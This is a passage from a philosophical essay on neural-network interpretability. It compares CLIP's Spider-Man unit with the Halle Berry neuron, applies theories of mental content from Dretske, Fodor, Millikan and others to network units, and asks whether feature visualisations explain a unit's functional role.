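CLIP has an image side and a language side, and training adjusts both so that an image and its caption get a high matching score. Unit 244, in the second-to-last layer of the image side, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, spiders, and images of the word "spider".

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported similar responses in single human neurons, which they recorded with electrodes in the brains of patients with epilepsy. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, even when she was dressed as Catwoman, and to drawings of her and her written name. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* says that the Spider-Man unit bears a "remarkable resemblance" to this neuron. The Decoder went further and presented the two as the same kind of neuron in its headline, *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously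 known only from humans*.

| | Halle Berry neuron and similar neurons | Spider-Man unit |
|---|---|---|
| Known likenesses | Respond to photographs, drawings and written names | Responds to photographs, drawings and written words |
| Known differences | Some also respond to spoken names | Receives only images, so it responds to words only as pictures |
| Open | What the person's brain uses the response for | Whether CLIP uses the response in a similar way |

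The similarities are not trivial, since Goh and colleagues contrast both with a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. But the similarities in their comparison are all in responses, not effects.

In Feucht and Bau's course notes, Sheridan Feucht objects that the analogy is a little odd, because CLIP's training requires it to map images to high-level features, and because the findings about the human neurons are themselves contentious. The human neurons may also differ from CLIP's units in their connection to memory. Quian Quiroga described his result as the far end of a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual memory-related information". Goh and colleagues quote him without the mention of memory and explain in a note that it was less relevant. But memory is relevant to the neurons' role, since Quian Quiroga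 discusses in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century* how such cells help to form memories. CLIP keeps no memory of the images it processes, so if that is the neurons' role, the Spider-Man unit cannot share it. This difference is essential to an argument about roles, but it does not matter if the claim is only that the two respond similarly.

*The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) describes an experiment that provides the closest evidence about whether the human brain uses these neurons' responses. Participants saw ambiguous images of Bill Clinton morphing into George Bush, and the neurons' responses followed what the participants reported seeing rather than how similar the images were. This correlation does not establish that the neurons contributed to the reports.

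With CLIP, researchers can test effects directly. Let x be the activations in the second-to-last layer of the image side, t the language side's list of numbers for a text, and W a matrix of weights. Ignoring the spatial layout of the image, the matching score is roughly

score = (x · Wt) / (|x| |t|)

Each entry of Wt measures how much one unit's activation counts towards that text. Goh and colleagues used this to find the units that contribute to sentences such as "I feel jealous". Because the formula is only approximate, they also tested the most important unit for each emotion they present. They raised the unit's activation while CLIP processed a blank image and confirmed that the score for the emotion word rose. The Spider-Man unit is in the same layer, so the same test would work for it. We would learn more about the unit's role from the result than from any further likeness to the Halle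 Berry neuron.

### Grandmother cells

Newspapers and magazines often connected the human neurons with the older idea of a "grandmother cell". The term came to mean a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex thing, such as one's grandmother, but the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin introduced it as a joke in a lecture at MIT in 1969. In his story, which Barwich retells, a surgeon removes the brain cells that encode a patient's memory of his mother. The patient still understands what a mother is but has lost all associations with his own. Encouraged, the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

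Lettvin's story is about the ablation of several cells. Later uses of the term "grandmother cell" describe a single cell by what makes it fire, rather than by what happens when it is removed. But the term still suggests that this cell does the recognising, so that someone who lost it would no longer know their grandmother.

The recordings do not support this. Zimmer (2009) reports an estimate by Quian Quiroga's group that any given image activates about 0.1 per cent of the neurons in the medial temporal lobe, where the group recorded. That is about a million neurons, so losing one should make little difference.

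Nor do the neurons respond to only one thing, although they may appear to in an experiment. The group used only about 100 images. Suppose that each neuron has a 0.1 per cent chance of responding to any image and that its responses are independent. The chance that a neuron which responds to Halle Berry ignores the other 99 images is then

0.999⁹⁹ ≈ 0.91

About nine in ten such neurons would seem to respond only to her. But if the patient can recognise 30,000 images, each neuron would respond to about 30 of them, which fits the group's estimate of a few dozen.

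The responses are not independent, because the neurons respond to related things. A neuron that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuron did not respond to pictures of Aniston next to her former husband, Brad Pitt. The label "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is therefore both too narrow and too broad. Quian Quiroga's group rejected the older term in the title of *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). In sparse coding, a small share of the neurons represents each thing, and each neuron helps to represent several things.

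Some researchers still defend the idea of grandmother cells. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a neuron that fired for pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and more weakly for Whoopi Goldberg. This is decent evidence that one neuron can have a meaning we can name, but it isn't evidence that the neuron works alone.

Goh and colleagues also avoid the term for CLIP's units, because these respond to associated things. A unit for Barack Obama, for example, responds weakly to Michelle Obama. They worry that even "concept neuron" would lead people to read too much into the units, and prefer to think of them as responding to topics. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units rather than a dedicated one. OpenAI looked for a "San Francisco" unit and found none, even though CLIP can often recognise that a photograph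 was taken there.

### Cells and programs

Some analogies concern the whole network and influence what people expect of its units. Olah and colleagues compare visualisations to the early microscope and call their research a kind of "cellular biology of deep learning". A reader who accepts this analogy will expect a network to have natural parts that the right instrument can reveal, and the same parts to recur in other networks, as cells do in other organisms.

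The essay admits that its evidence for such recurrence is anecdotal. It also describes a case where a part does not stay whole. One layer of InceptionV1 has a unit for cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that seem to respond mainly to dogs. Someone looking for the "car cell" in that layer would not find it. The history of the microscope does not favour pictures as explanations either. Robert Hooke published drawings of cells in 1665, but they did not show what cells do, and Theodor Schwann's early version of cell theory came only in 1839. (One of Schwann's three claims, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The essay mentions this to justify making bold claims of its own.)

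Another analogy compares a network to a computer program and its units to variables. Feucht and Bau suggest that neurons may be meaningful input variables for later layers, and Olah and colleagues describe reading algorithms off the weights. This analogy draws attention to how a unit's activation is used. Renaming a variable from "total" to "colour" doesn't change a program's output, because the output depends only on the calculations that set and use the variable. Changing a unit's label likewise doesn't change the network's output.

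The program analogy is the better guide to functional role, but it also creates false expectations. Programmers usually give each variable one purpose and can find every line that uses it, whereas a polysemantic unit carries several quantities at once and its activation may slightly affect hundreds of later units.

### What analogies are good for

Analogies have helped researchers decide what to test and how. Olah and colleagues took three of their tests of curve detectors from visual neuroscience: dataset examples, drawn curves and rotated photographs. Neuroscientists had already worked out what such tests can establish. All three measure a unit's responses, but neuroscientists have also long studied the effects of brain lesions, the biological counterpart of ablation.

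An analogy with human behaviour also led to a prediction about CLIP's outputs, which Goh and colleagues tested. In the Stroop effect, people are slower and make more mistakes when they name the colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. The researchers had noticed that writing on an object often changed how CLIP classified it, so they gave CLIP the same colour task. It made a great many errors, perhaps partly because it cannot slow down as people do.

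In Hesse's scheme, an open point in an analogy is a reason to run an experiment, and the result shows whether that point is a likeness or a difference. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when scientists collect only data that fit it. For example, if researchers look only for units that respond like known brain cells, they will keep finding such units and learn little about the rest.

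### When a label is taken for an explanation

Barwich argues that the term "grandmother cell" described a phenomenon without giving a mechanism. The term survived partly because nobody had a good alternative. A unit's label can likewise seem to explain a network's behaviour without giving a mechanism. If a unit is labelled from its responses, saying "CLIP recognises Spider-Man because it has a Spider-Man unit" adds only that something inside the network also responds to Spider-Man.

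OpenAI's account of its "finance neuron", unit 1330, is more informative but has a similar weakness. The unit responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, and OpenAI writes that forcing it to fire could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. In the experiments, the researchers added dollar signs to photographs, and CLIP classified 36.4 per cent of 1,000 images as piggy banks. But the added text changes the activations of many units, so the result does not show how much of the effect passes through unit 1330. The label also does not explain why CLIP chose "piggy bank", since "finance" fits a cash machine just as well. A better test would be to ablate unit 1330 and check whether adding dollar signs still changes the classification.

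An accurate label can still leave out a unit's functional role. High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 respond to fine patterns on one side of their receptive field and coarse patterns on the other. The name describes this exactly but doesn't explain why a classifier would need such units. Olah and colleagues think the detectors help find object boundaries, especially when the background is blurred.

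In CLIP, Goh and colleagues calculated that a unit for the years 2000 to 2012 contributes to "embarrassed", apparently because the language side associates that period with embarrassment. The unit's label does not indicate this. Another unit, labelled "toxic", responds to hate speech and sexual content. Goh and colleagues suggest that it might help CLIP match hateful images with captions that refute them, but the label would be the same if CLIP used the unit to match those images with captions that agree with them.

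## Whether a unit's meaning lies in its causes or its use

A label such as "toxic" can also be a claim about what a unit represents (its content). If a unit in CLIP represents toxic material, its response to a harmless picture is a mistake, not just another example of what activates it. Philosophers disagree about whether a state gets its content from what causes it or from how the rest of the system uses it.

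### Vehicles, contents and "features"

A representation's vehicle is the state that carries it, and its content is what it represents. The written word "Paris" has a pattern of ink as its vehicle and a city as its content. In a neural network, the vehicle might be one neuron's activation or a pattern of activations across a layer, and the content might be wheels.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both a representation's vehicle, the part of the network that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. Researchers who report that a sparse autoencoder has 8,192 features are counting vehicles, while those who report that a network has learned the feature "fur" are naming a content. Whether InceptionV1 represents curves with ten neurons or with one block of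 16 values is a question about vehicles. Answering it doesn't settle whether those activations represent curved lines, the outlines of objects or the shape of a surface, which is a question about content, and answering the question about content doesn't settle the one about vehicles.

A feature visualisation is an input, not a vehicle or a content. We can conclude that the unit represents the wheel in the picture only if a unit represents whatever it responds to most strongly, and that is not true on any of the main theories of content.

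The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts Dennis Stampe's 1977 objection to the older idea that representations resemble what they represent. The objection applies even to pictures, which the idea might seem to suit. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in causing it. Resemblance also runs in both directions, yet Judy does not represent her photograph. A neuron's activation is a number, such as 0.666, and does not look like anything.

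### Causes and information

The simplest causal theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a unit fires on wheels and sometimes on clocks. Because clocks are among its causes, its content is "wheel or clock" and its response to a clock is correct. The theory makes error impossible, because whatever causes an apparent mistake becomes part of the content. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

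Fred Dretske's theory of 1981 uses information instead of causation. A state R indicates a condition C if

P(C | R) = 1

that is, if C is certain to hold whenever R occurs, given suitable background conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives Dretske's example of a doorbell. The bell indicates that someone is at the door if only people ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. If people start making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels start ringing them, it no longer does.

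A state can indicate several things at once. Every picture that activated the imaginary pet unit showed a pet and therefore an animal, so the unit's firing indicated both. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe the same problem for simple cells in the visual cortex. If carrying information were enough for representation, such a cell would at once represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a piece of texture.

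*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that information of this kind also cannot be false, because if R occurs without C, then R did not indicate C. Dretske therefore suggested that a state acquires its content during a period of learning and can be wrong after that. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He added that a fox shown to the learner just before the end would also have triggered the "dog" state, so the learner could equally have acquired the content "dog or fox".

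Part of this objection is easier to answer for neural networks, because training usually stops at a definite step and the weights then stay fixed. But the rest still applies, because if a clock would have activated the wheel unit on the last step of training, the training has not ruled out "wheel or clock" as the unit's meaning.

Fodor's own solution was asymmetric dependence. For a unit to mean "wheel", his theory requires three things:

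1. It is a law that wheels make the unit fire.
2. Anything else that makes it fire does so only because wheels do. Without the link from wheels there would be no link from clocks, but without the link from clocks there would still be one from wheels.
3. This dependence holds at the present moment and is not just a matter of history.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, and whose saliva did not mean "food".

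Wheels and clocks probably activate the unit through the same earlier units, which detect round outlines. Cutting the connections from those earlier units would break both the link from wheels and the link from clocks, so neither would be more basic than the other. The link from a certain round pattern in the image is still basic, because the unit would respond to that pattern even if wheels looked different. Fodor's theory would then give the unit the content "a certain kind of round pattern" rather than "wheel".

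Fodor's critics also imagined microelectrodes that trigger a brain state directly, whether or not dogs can trigger it. Steering activates a network's unit directly in the same way, so any unit, including one that responds to wheels, can be activated by something that does not depend on wheels.

### Conceptual role

Some philosophers, including Ned Block and Gilbert Harman, hold that a mental state's content is determined by its role in thought, meaning which states lead to it and which other states and actions it leads to. Logical words are the standard example. A symbol means "and" if we can infer both A and B from a sentence that joins them with it. A causal theory has trouble explaining this meaning, because "and" does not stand for anything in the world that could cause the symbol to occur.

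This theory's account of content is the closest of all the theories to what interpretability researchers mean by functional role. On a strict version, the neuron h₁ would have different content in the AND network and the XOR network, because the two networks use its activation differently.

A serious objection to strict functional-role theories is that any change to a unit's connections would change its content slightly. Two image classifiers trained from different random weights might then have no contents in common, even though both recognise wheels.

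A role confined to the inside of the system may also fail to determine what the system's states are about. Two networks could have identical weights, with one receiving photographs and the other sonar maps of the seabed. A ring of rocks in a sonar map could produce the same input numbers as a wheel in a photograph. Every unit would have the same internal role in both networks, yet it would be strange to say that the sonar network represents wheels. Harman avoids this problem by extending the role to include the things in the world that cause perceptions and those that actions affect. Block keeps the role internal and adds a separate component for reference. Both therefore need facts about the unit's causes as well as its use.

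### Functions on the input side and the output side

Teleological theories derive a state's content from its selected function, which is the effect for which selection or learning preserved the state. They allow for error because a state can fail to perform its selected function. Defenders disagree about whether the relevant function concerns how the state is produced or how it is used.

Dretske's later theory bases a state's meaning on what produces it, although he also required that the state had been recruited to cause a movement. On this theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He tested the theory on the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. Magnetic north pulls them downwards, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up into the oxygen and die. The magnets have misrepresented something if their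 function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Natural selection does not settle which function they have, because the magnets indicated oxygen-free water by indicating magnetic north.

Dretske's first response was to require that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. This seems to support the claim that CLIP's Spider-Man unit represents Spider-Man, since the unit responds to photographs, drawings and the written word "spider", which have little in common as patterns of pixels. But someone who thinks the unit represents only pixel patterns could say that it represents "this pattern or that pattern or that one". Barry Loewer objected to Dretske's requirement that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list of patterns is then complete. A network's list is complete when training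 stops.

Neander also starts from how a state is produced. On her theory, a sensory state represents the property that the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. This is a mixed view because it uses a state's causes to narrow down its content and uses selection to distinguish normal causes from abnormal ones.

Millikan looks instead at the consumers of a representation, the systems that use it. Its content is the condition that had to hold for past consumers to succeed in the normal way by using it. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving helped beavers only when there was danger. It can mean this even if most slaps are false alarms.

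In 1989 Millikan held that how a representation is produced is irrelevant to its content. If that is right, a description of the inputs that activate a unit never states the unit's content, though it may provide evidence about it. She also argues that a visual system cannot have the function of maintaining a correlation between a type of state and a type of thing, since one person's visual system has no control over what another's does in the presence of red.

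### What the frog's cell means

Frogs snap at flies, and some inner state connects seeing the fly with snapping. For simplicity, suppose this state is the firing of a single cell. Bergman lists the usual candidates for its content: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. A pellet from a BB gun might trigger the state just as reliably, but nobody thinks the state means "pellet".

| Theory | What the cell's firing means | Is firing at a pellet an error? |
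|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Anything that triggers it, including pellets | No |
| Dretske's indication (1981) | A small, dark, moving thing, if pellets are around | No |
| Dretske's function of indicating | Unsettled between all three candidates | Unsettled |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
| Neander's function of responding | A small, dark, moving thing | No |
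| Conceptual role | Roughly, something to snap at and swallow | Unsettled |
| Millikan's consumers | Food | Yes |

Fodor's answer follows from his second condition. Flies trigger the cell only because they are small, dark and moving. If the cell stopped responding to small, dark, moving things, it would stop responding to flies, but if flies became large and pale, it would still respond to small dark things. For Neander, the frog's eyes and brain are working normally when the cell fires at a pellet. An error would require a malfunction, for example a damaged frog whose cell fires at a large stationary object. In Millikan's theory, the consumer is the system that snaps and digests, and this system helped the frog's ancestors only when there was something nutritious to swallow.

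"Fly" is a surprisingly weak answer, although most people would give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a parallel dispute about rabbits that freeze when certain neurons respond to dogs. One could argue that the neurons mean "dog" and not "thing that looks like a dog", because only real dogs eat rabbits. But "predator" explains the rabbits' survival even better than "dog" does. By the same reasoning, "food" is a better answer than "fly".

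The theories differ about content even though they are compatible with all the same facts about the frog. The cell responds to small, dark, moving things, its firing makes the frog snap, and snapping fed the frog's ancestors because most of those things were edible. A biologist who knew this could predict when the frog will snap, when it will go hungry and what would happen if we destroyed the cell. These predictions would be the same whether the biologist took the firing to mean "food" or "small dark moving thing".

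### A wheel unit that serves to recognise cars

Suppose a unit in an image classifier fires only on wheels, and its only important effect is to excite a later unit for cars. Of 1,000 training photographs that activate it, 950 show cars and 50 show bicycles.

When the unit fires, the photograph contains a wheel with probability 1 and a car with probability 0.95. Dretske's 1981 definition requires a probability of 1, so the unit indicates wheels but not cars. But if the dataset contained no bicycles, both probabilities would be 1, and the unit would indicate cars too. On Neander's theory, the unit's content is close to what it detects, such as a wheel or a wheel-like pattern, provided that training counts as selecting the unit for this response.

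On Millikan's account, the car unit is the consumer of the wheel unit's signal. Training preserved the connection between the two units because it helped the network classify cars correctly, and it helped only when a car was present. This suggests that the wheel unit means "car", and that its firing misrepresents the 50 bicycles as cars, even though they have wheels.

The way the car unit uses the signal also matters, so that conclusion may be premature. In InceptionV1, wheels excite the car unit when they are low in its field of view, and windows excite it when they are high. This arrangement would make little sense if the wheel unit simply meant "car". The signal serves as evidence about one part of a car in one place, and the network combines it with evidence about other parts. A use-based theory that takes this into account could assign the wheel unit the content "lower part of a car"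 or even "wheel".

The number of later units that use a signal also matters. If one unit used it to recognise cars and another used it to recognise bicycles, the presence of a car could not explain the success of both. Their successes would instead share the presence of a wheel. Evidence about how later units use the signal can therefore support the same label as a visualisation, but for a different reason.

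### Requiring both information and use

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the principles behind most of these theories into information principles and use principles. On an information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training. On a use principle, a state represents X, roughly, if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X.

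He connects each principle with a method in interpretability. Probing relies on information. Researchers train a second, simple network to read a property from the activations, and if it succeeds, they conclude that the activations represent that property. Causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. In one experiment, researchers corrupted a language model's processing of "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations brought back the answer "Paris".

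According to Chalmers, most philosophers doubt that either principle is enough on its own. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use often leaves several meanings possible. Theories increasingly combine the two, and so do experiments. In one, researchers trained a language model on moves in the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. They then changed the pattern for a black piece on one square into the pattern for a white piece, and the model made moves that suited the altered board. The correlation suggested what the pattern might represent, and the intervention showed that the model used it that way.

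In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria of this kind for language models. *Representation in large language models* (2025) states two of them, that a pattern of activations must carry information about a property and that the system must use that information to perform a task. Harding's third criterion is that the activations could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

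The use criterion requires showing which of the information in a unit the network uses. Ablating the wheel unit might make the network worse at recognising cars, which would show that the network uses the unit. But the unit carries information about wheels, roundness and tarmac, and the ablation removes all of it at once. Williams and colleagues mention Harding's similar objection to a method that repeatedly deletes the directions from which a probe can read a property. She argues that this method cannot distinguish the content a researcher has proposed from other content that occurs alongside it.

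A better test would separate the candidate meanings. For example, we could put a clock where a car's wheel should be and check whether the unit still fires and still raises the score for "car". If the network mistakes a box with two clocks under it for a car, and ablating the unit prevents the mistake, we could explain the error by saying the unit misrepresented the clocks as wheels.

Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be a criterion for representation. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything alone, so a test for representation need not include the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds the criterion redundant for its own purposes. Chalmers regards it as a condition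 that any good theory of content should meet, rather than as something that determines content. This view fits the cases above best. The possibility of error counts against the simple causal theory, but it doesn't help us choose between "wheel" and "car", since a unit could be in error under either reading.

### A network that nobody trained

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like Davidson but has no past. If content depends on history, nothing that goes on in Swampman's head is about anything. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of the author's colleagues, whose main reason for not adopting a teleological theory was the Swampman case.

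The equivalent for neural networks is a network whose weights come from a random number generator and happen to match those of a trained image classifier exactly. A copy of the trained network's file would not be equivalent, because its weights would still result from the original's training. Every unit in the random network has the same g and h as in the trained one. The random network recognises cars equally well, and its wheel unit has the same visualisation and effects.

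Causal and informational theories based only on present relations give this unit content as soon as the network receives photographs. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) contrasts Fodor's theory, in which the relevant dependencies hold at one time, with Dretske's, in which they involve the state's history. Conceptual-role theories also give the unit the same content as its trained twin, if both networks receive the same kinds of input. But the unit has no content on Millikan's theory, Neander's theory, or Dretske's later theory, because neither evolution nor learning selected it for anything.

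Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Nicholas Shea takes a position between these views. Shea accepts that a new Swampman's states have no settled content, but thinks they can acquire it once Swampman interacts with the world, learns from feedback and settles into successful patterns. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, also lets Swampman's states gain content, provided that something that confers a function explains why the underlying structures continue to exist.

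This is a problem for an image classifier, which may learn nothing after its weights are fixed. If it is only stored on a disk, its wheel unit might never acquire content on Shea's theory. But suppose an engineer tests a million random networks, keeps this one because it recognises cars and deletes the rest. The wheel unit then still exists partly because it helps the network recognise cars. This seems to satisfy Lalor's condition, and some teleological theorists accept that selective retention can give something a function even if nothing is copied. A critic could reply that this function depends on the engineer's intentions, whereas these theories aim to explain content without assuming anyone's thoughts.

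History sometimes determines what something represents. If spilled chemicals happened to produce a perfect likeness of Judy on photographic paper, the result would not be a photograph of Judy. Defenders of historical theories can say that the random network's units are like this, because a unit's content depends on where its weights came from. That may seem absurd, but the comparison shows that it is a coherent position, though not that content works the same way in networks as in photographs.

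Ordinary trained networks have a history, but it may not be the kind that meaning requires. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some language models, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback, do have the required causal and historical relations to the world. They think a model could acquire these relations from text alone, and that training on images would not guarantee them. Their claim concerns the model's internal states and outputs in general, so it does not settle what any one unit means.

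### Whether content adds anything to functional role

A deflationary response is to stop asking what units mean, because once we know a unit's functional role, there may be nothing left to find out. The XOR network supports this view. We know every weight in it and can predict the result of any intervention, so adding that h₁ "means" both inputs are on would not improve any prediction.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank customer, Lucie, who asks why the bank's neural network has given her a low credit score. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network, whose output is 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself, because only the network as a whole assesses her credit.

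Philosophers' failure to agree on a theory of content also helps the deflationist. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan says that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as those we assume mental representations have. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* calls this indeterminacy the main objection to the teleological theories. If the frog's cell has no definite content after decades of debate, a channel in an image classifier probably has none either.

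Cappelen and Dever reply to the related view that we should treat a network's output as evidence, not as a statement with content. They imagine a network whose light blinks at photographs of stop signs. Someone who avoids talk of content might call it a reliable stop-sign detector. But training shows only that it responds to some complicated property S, which most of the positive examples had and most of the negative ones lacked. If an attacker changes a few pixels and the light stops blinking, we say that the network has misclassified the sign. In saying so, we assume that the network was supposed to detect stop signs. If it was only responding to S, the altered picture lacks S and the network has made no mistake. They conjecture that a full theory of evidence and reliability would be close to a theory of content.

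This reply is good for a network's outputs but weaker for its inner units. People who build a classifier decide what its outputs should mean, so we can call "bedroom" the wrong answer for a ski resort without assigning meaning to any unit inside. The deflationist can then describe the unit's part in the error causally, by saying that the attack raised the activation of a unit that usually responds to beds, which raised the score for "bedroom".

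That explanation still depends on the word "usually". To call the unit's response abnormal, deflationists have to distinguish responses that help the network classify pictures correctly from those that interfere. For the wheel unit, they have to count its response to a car's wheel as part of how the network recognises cars, and its response to a clock as a cause of failure. A theory of content based on use makes much the same distinction. Deflationists can decline to call this "meaning", but they will need the distinction to explain the network's errors.

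Attributing content to units also allows comparisons that a list of connections does not. One classifier might detect wheels with a single neuron and another with a direction across fifty neurons. Saying that both represent wheels identifies what they share and helps to explain why both fail on a car with its wheels covered. A deflationist could say instead that each network has a state that responds to wheels and contributes to recognising cars. This description is just as informative, and it also mentions both a cause and a use.

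## Whether pictures are aids to a functional account or replacements for one

Anyone who describes the wheel unit by both a cause and a use has to learn the cause somehow, and a picture is often the quickest way. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the researcher then does with the picture. In a functional account, a picture can have three legitimate standings:

- An aid suggests a hypothesis. A researcher sees wheels in a visualisation and wonders whether the unit helps the network to recognise cars. Other tests then decide whether it does.
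- Evidence makes one hypothesis more probable relative to another.
- A part of the explanation identifies something the explanation refers to, such as the pattern that an earlier unit responds to. Without the picture, the explanation would have a gap.

A picture replaces a functional account when someone asks what a unit contributes and receives only an image of what activates it, perhaps with a label. We can check for this by asking the researcher what ablating the unit would change. If the researcher has no answer, they had no functional account for the picture to support.

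Whether a picture is evidence depends on which hypotheses we compare. Bayes's rule gives the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the picture:

new odds = old odds × P(picture | H₁) / P(picture | H₂)

Suppose the unit responds either to wheels (H₁) or to tarmac (H₂), and the two hypotheses start out equally probable. If a wheel-like visualisation has a probability of 0.8 under H₁ and 0.1 under H₂, the ratio is 8. The odds are then 8 to 1 in favour of H₁, so its probability is about 89 per cent.

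Let H₁ be the hypothesis that later units use the activation as a sign of wheels, and H₂ the hypothesis that they use it as a sign of anything round. Both are about what happens after the unit fires. If the picture is equally probable under both, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The picture is evidence about how later units use the activation only if some pictures are more probable under one use than under another.

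### The argument that a visualisation does not explain a unit

The case against offering pictures as explanations has three premises:

1. Explaining a unit means saying what difference it makes to the system.
2. A feature visualisation fixes only what drives the unit hardest.
3. Units that are alike in what drives them hardest can differ in what they do.
4. So a feature visualisation does not explain a unit.

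The argument also assumes that an account that fits two units equally well cannot explain a difference in what they do. A defender of pictures could say that explanations always rely on background knowledge, and that a picture of a wheel may be enough when combined with knowledge of the network. That may be true, but this knowledge would have to include how later units use the activation, which the picture does not show.

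An explanation of a unit needs to say what difference the unit makes only when the question is about what it contributes. If someone asks why the wheel unit fired on a clock, "it responds to round outlines with spokes" may be a full answer. A researcher who wants to use a snow unit to find snowy photographs in an archive needs to know when it fires, but nothing about later layers. Philosophers of science also recognise several kinds of explanation. *Different types of explanation across biological fields* lists causal, mechanistic and mathematical explanations, among others, within biology alone.

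This restriction matters less than it may seem, because researchers often want to know what a unit contributes. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that interpreting neurons is essential to understanding a network's decisions. But they treat a neuron's "functionality" and its "concept" as the same thing, and they find the concept by looking at what activates the neuron, which describes the inputs it responds to rather than its effect on the network's decisions.

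The claim that a visualisation establishes only what drives a unit hardest may credit it with too much, since the search may stop at a local maximum and a penalty or generator may add details. The claim is also an objection only to pictures of what activates a unit, not to pictures in general. When Bau and colleagues ablated tree units in an image generator, it produced pictures of churches with fewer trees, which showed what the units contribute. Lehky and Sejnowski's diagrams showed each unit's outgoing weights.

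A more ambitious reply is that a unit's best stimulus also shows how the network uses the unit, because training would not have kept a response to wheels unless later layers used it. Training adjusts a unit according to its effect on the error, so a strong and specific response is some evidence that the activation was useful. However, a response to wheels could have been useful as a sign of wheels, cars or roundness. In the shading network, training gave units a strong response to bars although the training data contained no bars.

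Research by Ari Morcos and others found that how selectively a unit responds can be a poor predictor even of its importance for the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this research, along with Bau and colleagues' interpretable units, whose ablation did affect the output. The premise about training may therefore hold for some units, but a researcher has to ablate units to find out which ones.

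The remaining premise, that similar units can have different functions, is the most secure. The AND and XOR networks share a neuron that has a different function in each. It is less clear how often this happens in large networks. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' comparison, input-side and output-side descriptions were similar for fewer than half of the latents. If the two descriptions matched for nearly all units, a picture would be good evidence of how the network uses a unit, though it still wouldn't describe that use.

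So the argument shows that a visualisation alone is not enough to determine what a unit contributes. This conclusion is weaker than the original, and it is consistent with pictures being aids, evidence or parts of an explanation.

### A regress of roles

The best argument for pictures starts from the fact that functional accounts rely on names for the units they describe. For example, the role of the wheel unit is to excite the car unit when wheels are low in the car unit's field of view. Without the names, this becomes "unit 12 excites unit 40 when unit 12 is active low in unit 40's field of view." That sentence may be accurate, and we can use it to predict what ablating unit 12 will do to unit 40, but nobody could tell from it that the network recognises cars. Explaining unit 40 by its effect on unit 71 doesn't solve the problem, because we then have to explain unit 71.

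Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, describes the same problem in computer programs. A reader cannot understand the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are, but x and y ultimately get their meaning from how the program uses them.

The relations between units are not enough to determine what each unit means. Similarly, the equation x = y + 1 has infinitely many solutions, and rewriting it as y = x − 1 does not rule any of them out. Once we learn that x is 4, we know that y is 3. A functional account likewise needs some units whose meaning we can establish independently of the other units.

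The regress has natural stopping points, because we know what a network's inputs and outputs are. The AND and XOR networks are so small that we can describe everything in them in terms of their inputs and outputs. Olah notes that this is also possible for some larger networks, including transformers that have attention but no MLP layers. He compares these networks to functions that a programmer can describe by their arguments and return value, without referring to intermediate variables.

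In most networks, functions like ReLU between the layers make this impossible. The only practical way to describe a unit ten layers deep is through other units. Some of those have to be identified by what activates them or by what they do to the output, because relations among units alone can't link any unit to wheels, cars or words.

A functional account therefore needs facts about inputs, outputs or both, but facts about inputs are not sufficient. Olah also argues against relying on them alone, because there are far too many possible inputs. With 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and every further feature doubles the number. A neuron that takes those 20 features as input has only 20 weights and a bias. These describe its behaviour completely and briefly, provided that we know what the features are.

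### Pictures as variable names

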